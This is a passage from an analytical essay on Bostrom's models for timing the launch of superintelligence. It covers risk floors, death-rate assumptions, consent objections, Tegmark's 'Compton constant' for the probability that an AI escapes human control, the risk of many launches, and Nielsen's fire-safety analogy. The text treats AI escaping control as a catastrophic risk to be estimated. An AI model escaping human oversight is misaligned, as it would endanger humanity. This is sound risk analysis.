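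The appendix on timing gives the risk as p0 e^(−rt), where p0 is the starting risk and r is the rate of safety progress, so the risk falls towards zero. A later appendix varies the rate of progress but also sets no minimum risk. Progress there is moderate until a system capable of superintelligence exists, then very rapid for weeks or months because researchers can study the real system. It stays fast for perhaps a year, returns to a moderate rate for several years, and then continues very slowly for ever. If that final rate were 1 per cent a year, for example, the risk would take 69 years to halve, so for people alive today the slow decline would be nearly the same as a lasting minimum.

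Bostrom finds that the best pause in this version often lasts a few months or a few years and begins once the system exists. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Adding a floor to his simpler curve, and writing r0 and k for the starting risk and the rate of progress as before, gives:

t* = (1/k) ln[(r0 − f)(m0 + k) ÷ (m0(1 − f) − m1)]

With Bostrom's death rates, a starting risk of 50 per cent and k = 0.1, the best wait is about 9.5 years without a floor. A floor of one in a thousand shortens it by three or four days. The best wait is 8.9 years with a floor of 5 per cent and about 6.6 years with one of 20 per cent. With a floor of 40 per cent, people should launch at once, and with one above 97 per cent, they should never launch. This agrees with Bostrom's own results for cases in which safety work achieves almost nothing. If the risk stays at 95 per cent, launching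 gives an expected 70 years (5 per cent of 1,400), which is more than the 40 years people would have without it. If the risk stays at 99 per cent, launching gives only 14.

The length of the wait depends far more on the choice of hazard than on the floor. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and k = 0.1, Binder's model gives a wait of 30 years, while Bostrom's gives between three and four months. Binder's hazard is the extinction of humanity, set at 0.1 per cent a year, and Bostrom's is the death of individuals, at 2.5 per cent a year.

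Even for individuals, an annual death rate of 2.5 per cent is too high for the near future. It would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, but 170,000 people die each day, which comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 per cent of the population. The lower rate is compatible with an average of 40 remaining years because most people alive today will die decades from now. The best launch date depends on the death rate at that date, so using 0.8 per cent in the formula lengthens the wait from a few months to about 11 years, or somewhat less because the population would grow older during the delay. Bostrom changes many of his other assumptions, for example by giving less weight to distant years, but he keeps the death rate constant before launch except for a possible jump when the technology becomes available.

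In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole framework. He objects that it leaves out future generations, although much of Bostrom's earlier work was about them. He also thinks that most people would refuse anything like the gambles in Bostrom's paper, even for a chance of living a thousand years. His main objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgical patient agrees to the operation, whereas here a few people would decide for everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring everybody's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

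Bostrom states that he is examining only one moral perspective and that his results do not by themselves support any policy, which answers the charge that he overlooked future people. His 2003 work showed that, for someone who also counts future people, very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction. The objection about consent remains, and it applies equally to those who count only the living.

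### How far the physics cases carry over

In 2025 Max Tegmark, who had criticised the evidence for collider safety twenty years earlier, proposed with three MIT students that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant" before releasing very powerful systems. Freethought Blogs' *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) quotes a press report that defines it as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark himself had calculated a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence.

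The name refers to Arthur Compton's figure for the Trinity test, which Bethe thought Compton had made up. The figure has also changed in retelling. Pearl Buck printed it as about three in a million, but PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* gives it as slightly less than one in three million. Companies could still usefully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe openly enough for others to check, which nobody seems to have done for Trinity in 1945.

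A risk estimate as high as 90 per cent changes little when we allow for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. If Tegmark's argument has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 20 per cent in that case, the total risk is 83 per cent.

A more basic weakness of the comparison with Trinity is that preparation could not change whether the air would ignite in 1945, but engineers can change a system they build. Bostrom makes the same distinction when he separates safety work that improves an AI system from work that only shows how dangerous it is. So there is less reason to expect a fixed minimum risk when the danger comes from a built system than when it depends on a fact of nature.

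A built system can also surprise its designers, as the Castle Bravo bomb did, and people keep building new ones. Repeating the Trinity test would hardly have added to the risk, but a new AI system may have a fault that the last one lacked. If each system carried an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe, 100 systems would carry a combined risk of about 10 per cent. The timing models treat the launch as a single event, which Bostrom acknowledges is a simplification. A small minimum risk that hardly affects the date of one launch could matter a great deal over many launches.

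Testing may reduce the uncertainty. In Bostrom's model, developers think their system is equally likely to start with a risk of 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test the average risk is 40 per cent, and a pass lowers the estimate to about 24 per cent. Repeated passes justify an earlier launch and repeated failures a later one. But the model assumes that each test gives fresh evidence. If all the tests had the same blind spot, like a faulty oracle in software testing, a series of passes would make developers overconfident.

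In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) compares superintelligence with Castle Bravo and rejects the idea that good design can solve the problem. He repeats the common but doubtful account that the bomb's designers thought lithium-7 was inert, though his argument does not depend on it. He thinks the main danger is destructive technologies that nature allows but nobody has discovered yet. A superintelligence would speed up their discovery even if it did exactly what its owners wanted. Safeguards in one system would not help much, because people could remove them or build other systems without them. He compares this with trying to make matches that are safe for fire.

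Societies made fire safer by changing building materials, installing alarms and writing fire codes, not by redesigning matches. Nielsen notes that Americans were spending more than 300 billion dollars a year on fire safety by 2014. He thinks the world's vulnerability depends on its institutions, so this risk can fall too, though it may fall slowly and AI developers cannot lower it alone.

If he is right, Binder's assumption that success removes the background hazard is far too optimistic. If a well-behaved superintelligence lowered the yearly hazard only from 1 in 1,000 to 0.99 in 1,000, because new dangers replaced most of the old ones, launching it would improve humanity's expected survival only if the risk from the launch itself were below 1 per cent. If the new dangers were greater than the old ones, even a risk-free launch would reduce expected survival.
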